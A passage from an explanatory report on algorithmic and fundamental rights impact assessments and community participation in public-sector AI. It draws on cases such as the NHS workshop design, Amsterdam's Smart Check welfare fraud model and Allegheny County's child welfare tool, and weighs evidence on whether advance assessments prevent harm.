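The developers add what they learned to their assessment. The panel reviews the developers' plans by email over two to four weeks and can tell the committee whether it thinks the system should go ahead. A separate note-taker also reports on the workshop to the committee once the participants have checked the notes, so the developers can't hide awkward comments.

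Other parts of the design are weaker. The facilitator may be a researcher from the developer's own organisation, as long as she is impartial. She would be running a meeting in which strangers criticise her employer's product, so someone else should do it. Voting with sticky dots also favours widely shared worries. If each of ten people has three dots, the wheelchair user can give her concern only three of the 30, and it could easily finish last. The panel's prompts cover urgency, severity and how hard a harm is to detect, but a harm that could be grave or irreversible should stay on the list however few dots it gets.

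Only successful applicants must publish their assessments, although the committee may share anonymized lessons from the others. The public would therefore see few of the cases where the panel's concerns helped stop a project.

### What the workshop would cost

The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated the cost of a panel of 30 that reviews five projects:

- **Recruitment:** £3,000, at £100 a person.
- **Administration:** £2,000 to £4,000.
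- **Pay:** £13,800 to £20,700. This is 23 hours each, at £20 to £30 an hour.

The total is £18,800 to £27,700, or roughly £3,800 to £5,500 per project, excluding staff time, venues and software. This is probably too high, because it counts all 30 people at all five workshops, while the plan is for no more than twelve at each. If only those twelve also reviewed the developers' response, the paid hours would fall from 690 to 312 and the cost per project to between about £2,200 and £3,300.

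The first exercise, the workshop and the update would take developers about 7 to 11 hours, plus any time spent fixing the problems. That is little compared with the time it takes to build a medical product. A small council might find it harder to justify the money for one model, but it could share a panel with neighbouring councils.

### Whether anyone ran it

When the proposal came out, UKAuthority's *NHS to pilot algorithmic impact assessments for healthcare AI* reported that the NHS would test the assessment on requests for access to the Covid chest images and the planned platform. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, still describes the assessment as "being trialled", though the page carries a notice that the programme is complete. The platform may never have opened. NHS England's undated page *AI Imaging* describes it only as something the NHS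 is "looking to" create.

No results of the trial appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a panel ever met. The results might be in an evaluation of the whole NHS AI Lab, which was responsible for the trial. The Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024) commissioned that evaluation from a company owned by the University of Edinburgh, with a final report due in April 2025. The plan for the workshop is detailed and plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

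### Writing scenarios

In their exercise for the NHS, developers write down a best-case and a worst-case scenario. They consider the worst case both when the system fails and when it works as intended. They then list the harms and rate each one by how important, urgent, difficult to deal with and hard to detect it is.

A worst-case scenario in which the system works is harder to write than one in which it fails, but it is often more revealing. Suppose the housing model ranks every applicant correctly, and a couple living in their car are in the middle of the list. Each morning, several people in greater danger apply and are placed above them, so after eleven weeks the couple are still in the middle. An accuracy test would not find this problem, because the model has made no mistakes. The council could prevent it by raising applicants' priority the longer they wait.

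Affected people can write scenarios too. A man who has lived in his car might write that he would apply again after a month and exaggerate the danger he was in. The team would learn that the ranking rewards people who know what to write, and that honest applicants could be ranked lower.

In the NHS workshop, the panel starts from the developers' scenarios. This saves time but may keep the discussion close to harms the developers have already thought of. The panel could first spend ten minutes writing its own scenarios. Any scenario shows only that a harm is possible, and a vivid one about a hacker may get more attention than a dull one about a form that times out, even if the timeout would harm far more people.

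### Drawing a map from a public register

Some cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested whether people could use a register entry to work out how a system might cause harm. They chose Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It applies rules written by people and doesn't learn from data.

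Two city employees attended one workshop. Two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations attended another. The researchers gave participants a large paper map of the register's information about Avola, with a few additions from other public documents, and a worksheet with eleven questions. Participants spent 40 minutes correcting the map individually and another 40 comparing their changes.

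Their additions depended on their jobs:

- **The city employees** added the politicians who commission the system and rely on its risk assessments when they decide whether to approve it.
- **The civil society staff** added ways to complain, such as the data protection authority and the courts. They also wanted to know who had done the impact assessments and whether they covered the current version of the software.
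- **The ombudsman's staff** added youth support organisations and counsellors. One noticed that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

De Troya and colleagues combined the six maps and analysed the result with a method from safety engineering. An analyst decides which losses to prevent, maps who controls what, looks for actions that could be unsafe, and works out how they could lead to a loss. In one scenario, Avola uses an out-of-date record and recommends refusing an eligible claimant. The caseworker trusts the software because it seems only to apply the law. The claimant complains, but the city treats her complaint as an isolated case, so nobody notices that others have the same problem or corrects the software.

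The map helped the researchers find weaknesses in the checks around the software, which a test of the software alone would miss. The register recorded only that the city had done a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. De Troya and colleagues obtained the rights assessment and found that the city didn't track errors, which it considered "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

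The study involved no benefit claimants, and Avola was already in use. The participants were people who already help citizens challenge decisions, which is reasonable for a study of complaints and oversight. But they may not know what a claimant does when she gets a refusal she can't understand. The ombudsman's staff also found that the map didn't suit their work, which starts from the person rather than the system.

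A council that hasn't built a system yet could use the method by asking people to map a similar system listed in another city's register, then discuss what would be different in their own city.

### A participatory FRIA

Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing PaFRIA*, designed a version of the FRIA for deployers that involves affected people and follows the requirements of Article 27. They revised it repeatedly with deployers, affected users and experts. This exposed six groups of tensions, from which they derived principles for designing such an assessment.

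Working with both deployers and affected users should make the process easier for both to follow, but it doesn't show that people find more harms with PaFRIA than with an ordinary FRIA. Researchers could test this by having two groups assess the same system, one with PaFRIA and one with an ordinary FRIA, and comparing the harms they find. As with the Catalan tool, deployers will still have to copy the results into the European Commission's template.

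### Asking about a system that doesn't exist

All these methods have a timing problem. Before a team builds a system, it can still change almost everything, but nobody knows quite what the system will do. After a year of use, people know what it does, but it is harder to change because a council, for example, has already signed the contract and trained its staff. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this dilemma in 1980. The NHS chose to ask people early, when NHS England expected "greater flexibility to make adjustments".

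People who are asked about a system before it is built respond to the team's description of it. The team could describe the housing model as "a tool that helps us reach the most urgent families first" or as "a computer that decides who waits", and would probably get different answers. It could show participants both descriptions and ask what each leaves out.

It also helps to ask people about their current experience, because few applicants can predict how a ranking model will treat them, but most can describe the last time they applied. A woman might explain that she filled in the form on a cracked phone at a bus stop and left half the boxes blank. Even if she knows nothing about AI, the team can work out from this that the model may score incomplete forms badly.

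Mock-ups help people picture a system that hasn't been built. The council could give ten former applicants a sample letter about their score and ask what they would do next. Some might say they would appeal, but people often don't do what they predict, especially when they are cold, tired and afraid of annoying the council. The team could learn more by watching whether the applicants can find the phone number on the letter.

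Current applicants may also be afraid to criticise an organisation that is about to decide whether they get a room. A charity could interview them and pass their comments to the council without names. Former applicants have less to fear, but they may remember a process that has since changed. Those who found the charity or answered the survey may also have coped better than those who did not.

People who will apply in two years can't attend, because nobody knows yet who they are. Many of them have a home today and would see no reason to answer a survey about emergency housing. The team should therefore ask again during a small pilot, when applicants have real scores and waits to describe. It should do this before the council commits to the full contract, while the answers can still affect the decision.

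## What community input has found and whether it changed the system

A project team that consults affected people may learn about harms its experts would have missed, but those people usually also want the project to change. Most research on whether consultation uncovers missed harms comes from small workshops with no comparison group. The best evidence on whether it changes projects is the history of a few public systems, especially a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam.

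### Do affected people notice harms that experts miss?

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop for 16 queer people at an AI conference. Each group of four spent half an hour looking for harms in one hypothetical system.

One group considered a chatbot for queer teenagers that had been trained on transcripts of therapy sessions. Clinicians long treated being queer as an illness, and the group worried that the chatbot would pick up the attitudes that had driven queer people away from therapy. The group also thought the chatbot might help teenagers in hostile homes, who may have no safe way to see a therapist.

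Another group discussed software that removes sexual images from social media, and pointed out that queer users learn what is removed and start to censor themselves. Counting wrongly removed posts would not measure this harm. A third group considered the workers who label hateful posts to train moderation software. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, a queer worker can't safely explain why a day of reading homophobic abuse is so distressing.

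All four groups traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The worksheet may have prompted this, since it included questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" The participants also worked in AI or AI policy, so they weren't typical users. Because no ordinary auditors examined the same systems, we can't tell whether the participants found anything auditors would miss. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge this. They also describe the harms as consistent with patterns already in the research literature, so an expert who knew that literature might have listed many of them.

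For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. They showed the teachers real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths problem about picking pineapples and a simulated Captain Cook who described his voyages as feats of navigation. Some teachers objected that pineapples "don't represent us at all" and could be offensive because the fruit is associated with colonisation, and they would have preferred taro.

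The researchers had chosen those examples, with advice from local educators, so the faults that teachers found themselves are better evidence. One teacher had used ChatGPT to organise the year's Hawaiian stories and noticed that it had confused two stories about Maui, one in which he finds the islands and one about the sun. A general accuracy test would probably not check for this mistake, but someone whose class had just read the story could spot it at once. Half of the teachers said they had come across bias in AI tools they used for teaching.

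Across the workshops, the teachers' concerns about culture fell into five groups: factual errors, shallow references to Hawai'i, Western accounts of its history, a lack of diversity, and the treatment of Hawaiian culture as something in the past. However, the teachers were judging finished products, so the study doesn't show whether they could have predicted these faults from a description of an unbuilt system.

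A stronger test would give the same description to affected people and to experts, then compare their answers. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, made a similar comparison between people and a language model. They gave both short scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring and asked which harms could follow. The harms identified as plausible depended on the type of bias and the setting. But every scenario already described the system's biased behaviour, so the study didn't test whether people would notice it themselves. It also can't show whose predictions are right, because the systems were invented.

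In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared real harms with predictions made only by experts. They searched nearly 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, and extracted 2,863 distinct risks. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 recorded incidents.

Developers focused on technical limitations, safety and bias, which accounted for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers focused on governance, social effects and threats to human agency, which accounted for less than 15 per cent. Both groups paid too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents.

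Experts therefore overlook some harms, but the study included no affected people, who might have noticed them. The incident database may also miss the harms that affected people know best, because it relies on media reports. A voice-cloning fraud is more likely to make the news than a family that waits nine days for a room because a model misread its form.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application. If it looks suspicious, investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

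In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to eventually take over the caseworker's first check of welfare applications. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations.

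The city followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI. It chose a type of model whose scores people can explain, and left out nationality and gender. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a human rights assessment under the Dutch IAMA method. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte gave their approval.

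The Participation Council did not. This was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. Officials presented the plan to it in late 2021 and met it twice more. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, which published the city's account of the project, records three objections:

- The model treated year of birth, among other things, as a sign of possible fraud, which the council considered discriminatory.
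- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

According to the council's letter, about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. For every 1,000 applicants, the city would score about 970 honest people to look for 30 others. Officials could reply that a caseworker already checked every applicant, so nobody would face an extra check, but this would be convincing only if the model led to fewer investigations, which a pilot could test.

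This case comes closest to a comparison of experts and affected people assessing the same project. The experts had to consider proportionality, because a DPIA and an IAMA both cover it. The recipients, who knew what an investigation was like for the person under suspicion, gave a different answer to the same question. The case therefore doesn't quite show that the recipients found a harm the experts had missed.

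The city reduced the number of variables in the model, removed age and others that might introduce bias, and then continued with the project. The council refused to take any further part.

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications. They measured what share of each group it wrongly flagged for investigation, and did the same for caseworkers. Few organisations make this comparison. The table also includes the later results.

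| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | Nearly equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

To correct the first model, the analysts changed the weight it gave to past cases, depending on the applicant's nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that this could leave biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by data on past behaviour.

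In the 2023 pilot, the city used nearly 1,600 real applications to test whether the model treated groups equally and whether it was better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results, based on calculations the city ran for the journalists. The bias had reversed direction, and investigations had increased but were hardly any more likely to find a real problem.

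Lighthouse Reports suspects the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has published its data and code, so outsiders can check its account more easily than the city's. But the model replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, so neither account has a direct comparison of the two methods for the same months. Both accounts agree that the city couldn't rule out discrimination, which was the result that mattered most.

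In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. Its manager had wanted about one more year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

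The recipients therefore changed what went into the model, but the project continued for 20 months after their letter, until the pilot produced results that a politician couldn't defend. Their opposition may have made those results harder to defend, particularly in a country where a scandal over false fraud accusations had recently brought down the government. Nobody can tell whether Groot Wassink would have made the same decision without their opposition.

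### Allegheny County's child welfare tool

Since August 2016, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the tool scores the family's risk, and staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. The county commissioned an ethical review and two evaluations, and presented the process as a good example of responsible AI.

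In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed 22 documents about three public systems, including eight about this tool. They looked at whose views each document recorded, how it worded them, and what it left out.

The county's published answers to common questions describe community engagement as "a priority" and mention six meetings about the project, including three early ones with "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena found in another document that these stakeholders were county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions a family taking part.

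At the community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. In a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues, families raised the more basic objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign that parents may harm their children. A mother who has relied on public services for years has a long county record, while a richer mother who pays for private help may have almost none. According to Pandey and Saxena, no official document shows that the county received, considered or rejected this objection.

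The ethical review concentrated on accuracy and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate tool available. A 2024 evaluation covered accuracy and racial disparities, but not whether the county should use signs of poverty at all. Disparities are still worth measuring. Separate research found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and that staff reduced the gap to 9 per cent by using their own judgement.

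The documents support the claim that families are absent from the official record, but they can't show what people said at meetings. A parent may have raised the objection and the note-taker left it out, or there may have been no parent present. Pandey and Saxena meant to include a community group's document for each system to compare with the official ones. Their list has one for Detroit and one for Oakland but none for Allegheny, so their evidence of what families there thought comes from the 2019 study, three years after the launch.

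Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also the lead author of the county's report on developing the tool, so at least one of the people behind the model knew about the families' objection by 2019. The county therefore can't plausibly blame a lack of information for the objection's omission from the 2024 evaluation.

### How much power participants have

The two cases might be unusual. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects. At first sight, participants seem to have a lot of power. Communities led 39 of the projects, helped design another 26 and had a role in governing 22. Only six were public consultations.

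Mushkani's catalogue includes a project only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, so it leaves out, for example, a council that ran a survey and ignored the answers. The catalogue therefore can't show how common real influence is, and Mushkani warns against reading it that way. Delgado and colleagues' 2023 survey of more than 80 papers, cited by Pandey and Saxena, found that most projects only consulted people.

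The catalogue is more informative about when people take part. The counts overlap, because many projects involved people at several stages.

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
| --- | --- |
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

People most often took part in defining the problem and rarely in building the model. This may be reasonable, since few benefit recipients want to choose a learning algorithm. But some technical choices also determine who is harmed. Amsterdam's analysts chose to correct for nationality, which by one measure widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A parent on the Participation Council might have raised this concern, but the council had already withdrawn.

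### Objections to participation

Critics say that agencies often hold meetings, count them and build what they had already planned, and can then tell opponents that they consulted the community. Pandey and Saxena argue that this happens even when officials are sincere. An agency has to document participation, so it decides in advance what to record, such as attendance and comments on particular features. An objection to building the system at all fits none of these categories, so it goes unrecorded. They argue that better facilitation won't help, because the agency has chosen the categories before the meetings start.

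The Amsterdam case contradicts part of this theory. In its own account, the city plainly and accurately recorded the recipients' demand to stop the project and their reasons, yet it went ahead. A better form wouldn't have changed that decision, but a duty to publish a reasoned reply before starting the pilot might have.

Before Oakland, California, can acquire surveillance technology, its elected council must consider advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission and determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena consider this the strongest of the three arrangements they studied, because the police can't proceed without approval and have to make the case for the technology. The commission has no veto, though, and it has struggled to get information. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to provide documents that the commission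 had requested.

Detroit shows how an exception can weaken a rule that requires public input. In 2017 its police signed a contract for facial recognition without public input. Campaigners opposed it for years, but in 2020 the city council voted to extend the contract. A 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police use new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

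Another objection is that participation is unpaid work that falls on people with little time or money. Oakland's commission consists of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. Tawana Petty, who spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit, said she was "beyond exhausted". Paying people addresses part of this objection. The teachers in Hawai'i each received a $40 gift card for an hour, and Amsterdam paid members of its Participation Council a monthly allowance. But payment doesn't make up for being ignored, and the Amsterdam members still stopped cooperating on Smart Check.

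Payment can also leave a group dependent on the organisation it criticises. In January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended, the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention the model. There is no evidence that the city was punishing the council. Still, an advisory body that a city can abolish is in a weaker position than one with its own legal powers, staff and budget.

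Panels may also be unrepresentative. The Participation Council's fifteen members, some of them professional advocates, may not speak for Amsterdam's 35,000 welfare recipients. Smart Check's manager thought the council would never have approved the model because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. If a team is looking for harms, one person whom an investigator has visited at home can describe something everyone else missed, even if that person isn't typical. If the panel is judging whether most recipients would accept the system, its make-up matters a great deal, and a survey would be better evidence. On that question, the council's opposition doesn't look unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which benefit recipients fundamentally rejected the use of AI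 in welfare decisions. A right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and didn't change that rejection.

The most serious objection is that the agenda usually leaves out the option of not building the system. Amsterdam's recipients wanted the project to stop, and the city responded by removing variables. Officials can fairly reply that others also have an interest in how a city spends public money, and that elected politicians should make the decision. But Amsterdam's councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, more than three years after the city began working on the model. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city was informing them, not asking them to vote.

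Abandoning a system has drawbacks too. When Smart Check ended, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back" to a process that was also biased. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always told the city so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, endless paperwork and officials' distrust of people on welfare.

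At the first meeting in 2021, the city could have offered the council a choice between the model, the existing checks and spending the same money on something else. IJmker and a colleague later thought of hiring more staff to talk to residents in person. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

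## Does assessing a system in advance prevent harm?

Amsterdam's welfare model went through a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, yet it took a pilot to show that the corrected version was still biased. One case can't settle whether assessments work in general, and no published study appears to have compared the harm done by similar systems with and without them. The case for assessing in advance therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

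1. The team can foresee a harm while it can still change the system.
2. The team has the skill and the motive to look for that harm.
3. What it finds can change or stop the project.
4. Someone outside the project can check the work.

An honest and capable team could do without the outside check, but outsiders can't tell which teams those are.

### Can a team foresee the harm?

Many harms are predictable because they have happened before. A team can easily guess that a model trained on fluent English will misread clumsy English. Harms are much harder to predict when people later use a system for a different purpose.

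Some schools use AI to measure how well young children read. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports an expert's worry that someone might use the results to label children as slow readers or give them a diagnosis. A school could assess the tool as a way to choose suitable books and reasonably conclude that mistakes do little harm, since a teacher will soon notice a book that is too easy. Two years later, a new head teacher might use the same software's scores to decide who goes into the bottom set. A mistake could then hold a child back for years.

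General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, make this problem worse because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Suppose the council buys an AI assistant to help staff write letters. Within a month, caseworkers are using it to summarise housing applications, and one of them pastes in ten summaries and asks it to pick the most urgent. The assistant is now being used to prioritise housing applications, which nobody proposed or assessed. The supplier may also replace the underlying model overnight, making the council's tests out of date.

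*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for every partnership involving a model. It recommends updating an assessment after any material change in the model, the provider or the context. This only helps if the council notices the change, so the council could approve a short list of uses, treat anything else as a new project, and require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. The council would then assess a specific use it can test, such as "summarising housing applications", instead of everything a language model might do.

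One FRA interviewee suggested a traffic light rating for language models, so that public bodies wouldn't each have to analyse them. A shared rating could cover matters that are the same for every customer, such as whether the supplier keeps what staff type, but it couldn't show whether the assistant's summaries leave out the sentence about a violent partner.

### Do teams have the skill and a reason to look?

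Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, 26 with people from organisations that develop or use AI and 12 with experts. None of the 26 described their organisation assessing fundamental rights in a structured way. The organisations mostly assessed data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. One organisation that used AI in asylum cases called it an "unspoken premise" that the system didn't compromise the right to asylum.

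The table shows what the interviewees overlooked in the other four areas.

| Area | Example of a system | Main risks that providers and deployers raised | Right that no interviewee named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | Measures children's reading | Bias, privacy | Education |
| Employment | Ranks job applicants | Bias, privacy | Choosing an occupation and working |
| Law enforcement | Predicts prisoners' behaviour | Bias, raised by one deployer | Presumption of innocence and defence |
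| Public benefits | Summarises talks with applicants | Bias, privacy | Social security and social assistance |

The last column makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because people can worry about a harm without naming the right. Several interviewees in education recognised that the software could misjudge a child's reading, and one in public benefits mentioned loss of income. The answers from law enforcement are harder to excuse. The only provider and one of the two deployers knew of no particular risk to rights, yet experts told FRA that software for spotting false reports of theft could disproportionately affect people who speak the language poorly, such as tourists and immigrants.

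The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the interviews took place before the FRIA duty applied and before a template existed. The interviews therefore show how unprepared organisations were, but they aren't evidence that FRIAs fail. FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 research, but this hadn't necessarily led to better assessments.

People with the relevant expertise may also work in the wrong department. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) reports interviews with privacy professionals, at least five of whom had done a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Another feared that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". A data protection officer who notices that a model could cause people to lose their homes may decide that this is the housing department's responsibility.

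A supplier's motive to check its system for risks to rights depends partly on its customers. One provider told FRA that it had not developed internal guidelines because too few customers had shown an interest in rights. By contrast, an expert whose company assesses AI systems said that many clients request checks the law doesn't require. A council can therefore give suppliers a reason to check by making evidence about rights a condition of its contracts.

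### Can the findings change the project?

Two of FRA's examples show how differently organisations respond to what they find. One organisation that used AI in recruitment measured bias by gender and age, which made staff more aware of it but led to no new measures or policies. Another realised that its reading software might underrate children who spoke a different language at home. It asked the supplier to adjust the texts and to let schools record which children were second-language learners. FRA doesn't report whether the supplier agreed.

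*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) explains why companies might prefer the first response. Selbst, an American law professor, identifies two goals for compulsory assessments, which are to make developers consider harm early and to create records from which lawmakers and the public can learn. He argues that assessments will achieve the first goal only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance".

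A law on assessments has to leave companies some discretion, because they know their own systems best. Companies tend to interpret vague duties in terms of cost, reputation and legal exposure. Suppose an analyst at a retailer finds that its hiring tool selects Black women at half the rate of men. By the time the finding reaches the board, it may be described as "moderate litigation risk", and the cheapest response to that may be a longer disclaimer. Nobody has lied, but the board is now discussing legal risk instead of the tool's effect on Black women. The company can also point to its forms, training and ethics officer, and judges may accept these as evidence that it obeyed the law. Selbst takes this part of the argument from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied employers' responses to discrimination law.

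His evidence comes mainly from employment and privacy law, so it gives a reason to expect hollow AI assessments but doesn't show how common they are. He also limits his argument to private companies. Public bodies also have targets and budgets to protect, but they answer to politicians, and a politician ended the Amsterdam project.

Selbst wants the law to set clear minimum results and leave companies free to decide how to exceed them. For example, a law could forbid a housing model that misses urgent cases more than twice as often in one language group as in another. He accepts that precise standards may encourage companies to do the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent. But he expects some companies to do more, especially those with well-known brands or influential staff who care about the issue, and he expects others to copy them. He admits it's hard to tell how often this happens.

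Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that someone must first decide what to measure. They distinguish a harm, which is what a person suffers, from an "impact", which is the measure an organisation uses to represent it. For example, an environmental assessor might estimate how much pollution will enter a river, but the harm is a child's illness. If the permitted level is too high, the project passes and the child still gets ill. They note that levels of lead exposure once considered acceptable turned out to affect children's cognition and behaviour.

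Something similar may have happened with a system FRA studied that predicts how prisoners will behave. The deployer said two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system used, but an expert said it seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. Both could be right if the auditors examined each variable but never compared Roma prisoners' scores with those of other prisoners.

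The main example in Metcalf and colleagues is Facebook's 2018 human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, where critics accused it of helping to spread hatred against the Rohingya. About 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The consultancy that Facebook hired noted that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts inciting violence, and listed this as an impact on the right to security. According to Metcalf and colleagues, its report never mentioned the refugee crisis. Facebook could also decide what to do about the findings. It did remove accounts linked to the military, which Metcalf and colleagues attribute to both the assessment and public pressure. The assessment may therefore have done some good despite being narrow, but it came too late for people who had already fled.

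Metcalf and colleagues conclude that assessments create accountability only if a body that can order changes judges them. They also want affected people and several kinds of expert to help decide what counts as an impact, because any official list could miss real harms. Selbst instead wants the law or regulations to specify which harms count, so that companies can't leave out harms they find awkward. The two proposals are compatible, because a law could list harms that every team must measure and also require the team to add any that affected people raise, or publish its reasons for refusing.

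### Can anyone outside check?

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes the FRIA as a substantive process that builds in proportionality, participation and transparency through official oversight. A good FRIA does this, but Article 27 doesn't guarantee that every FRIA will.

FRA (2025) argues that self-assessment works only alongside independent, well-funded oversight. Some data protection authorities were already short of resources when FRA studied them in 2024. Suppose a national authority receives 4,000 FRIAs in a year and has five people to read them. Reading them all at half a day each would take 2,000 working days, about twice what five people can provide in a year. The authority could instead read every FRIA that is the subject of a complaint, plus a random tenth of the rest, so that deployers know a project might be checked even if nobody complains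 about it.

Publishing assessments would let journalists, charities and researchers do some of this work. CECU, the Spanish consumer organisation, wants deployers to publish full fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) where possible, and governments to set up national registers of algorithms and protect whistleblowers. It also wants affected people to be involved early enough, and with enough authority, to halt a system. CECU bases its recommendations on a review of existing methods and interviews with ten experts, which provide better evidence of what goes wrong than of whether its proposals would work.

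Pilots may make impact assessments look more thorough than they are in ordinary use. CECU found that trials of rights assessments with expert facilitators produced careful discussion, whereas organisations working with less supervision often produced minimal data protection assessments.

Selbst is less sure about publication, because he expects secretive technology companies to resist strict transparency rules and reveal as little as they can. But the public can't learn from records that no outsider sees, and he considers that learning the best reason to require assessments. Regulators could receive the full document while the public gets a version with compulsory contents, such as error rates for each group. A member of the public in Spain described a more basic problem to FRA, wondering how anyone could complain about a system they had never heard of.

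### Changes that leave no trace

Supporters of assessments can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that having to complete one can change decisions before it is written. A developer who knows she will have to justify using nationality may leave it out of her first version. A manager may never propose scoring tenants by their social media posts, because he would have to sign the assessment. Neither decision appears in the finished document, so a researcher who compares it with the final system will underestimate the assessment's effect.

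The cost of a full assessment can also give developers a reason to add safeguards early. Selbst cites the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen's work on US environmental law, under which developers can do a shorter assessment instead of a full impact statement if they adopt practices that officials have already accepted. If AI law worked the same way, many of the safest projects would never produce a full assessment, and those available to researchers would come disproportionately from riskier projects.

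But an organisation can also avoid an assessment by describing its system differently. Interviewees sometimes told FRA that a system wasn't high-risk for reasons unrelated to the legal definition, such as that it didn't process personal data or that existing safeguards had ruled out any risk. People discussing the same system sometimes classified it differently. A city could therefore respond to the FRIA duty by redesigning its debt model or by calling it an "administrative aid". It is plausible that the duty leads to improvements nobody sees, but they can't count as evidence that assessments prevent harm until someone finds a way to detect them.

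### Do assessments cost more than they prevent?

Some people who must comply with the AI Act share Raposo's view that it demands too much. One person working in public benefits told FRA that they were "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning rules and guidelines. Others expected the Act to help careful suppliers compete with careless ones. Neither side has good figures for what assessments cost or how much harm they prevent.

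Suppose an assessment of the emergency housing model takes £9,000 of staff time, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the design has a serious fault, which would do £300,000 worth of harm. The expected harm is £60,000. The assessment is worth its cost if it has at least a 15 per cent chance of getting the fault fixed, because £9,000 is 15 per cent of £60,000.

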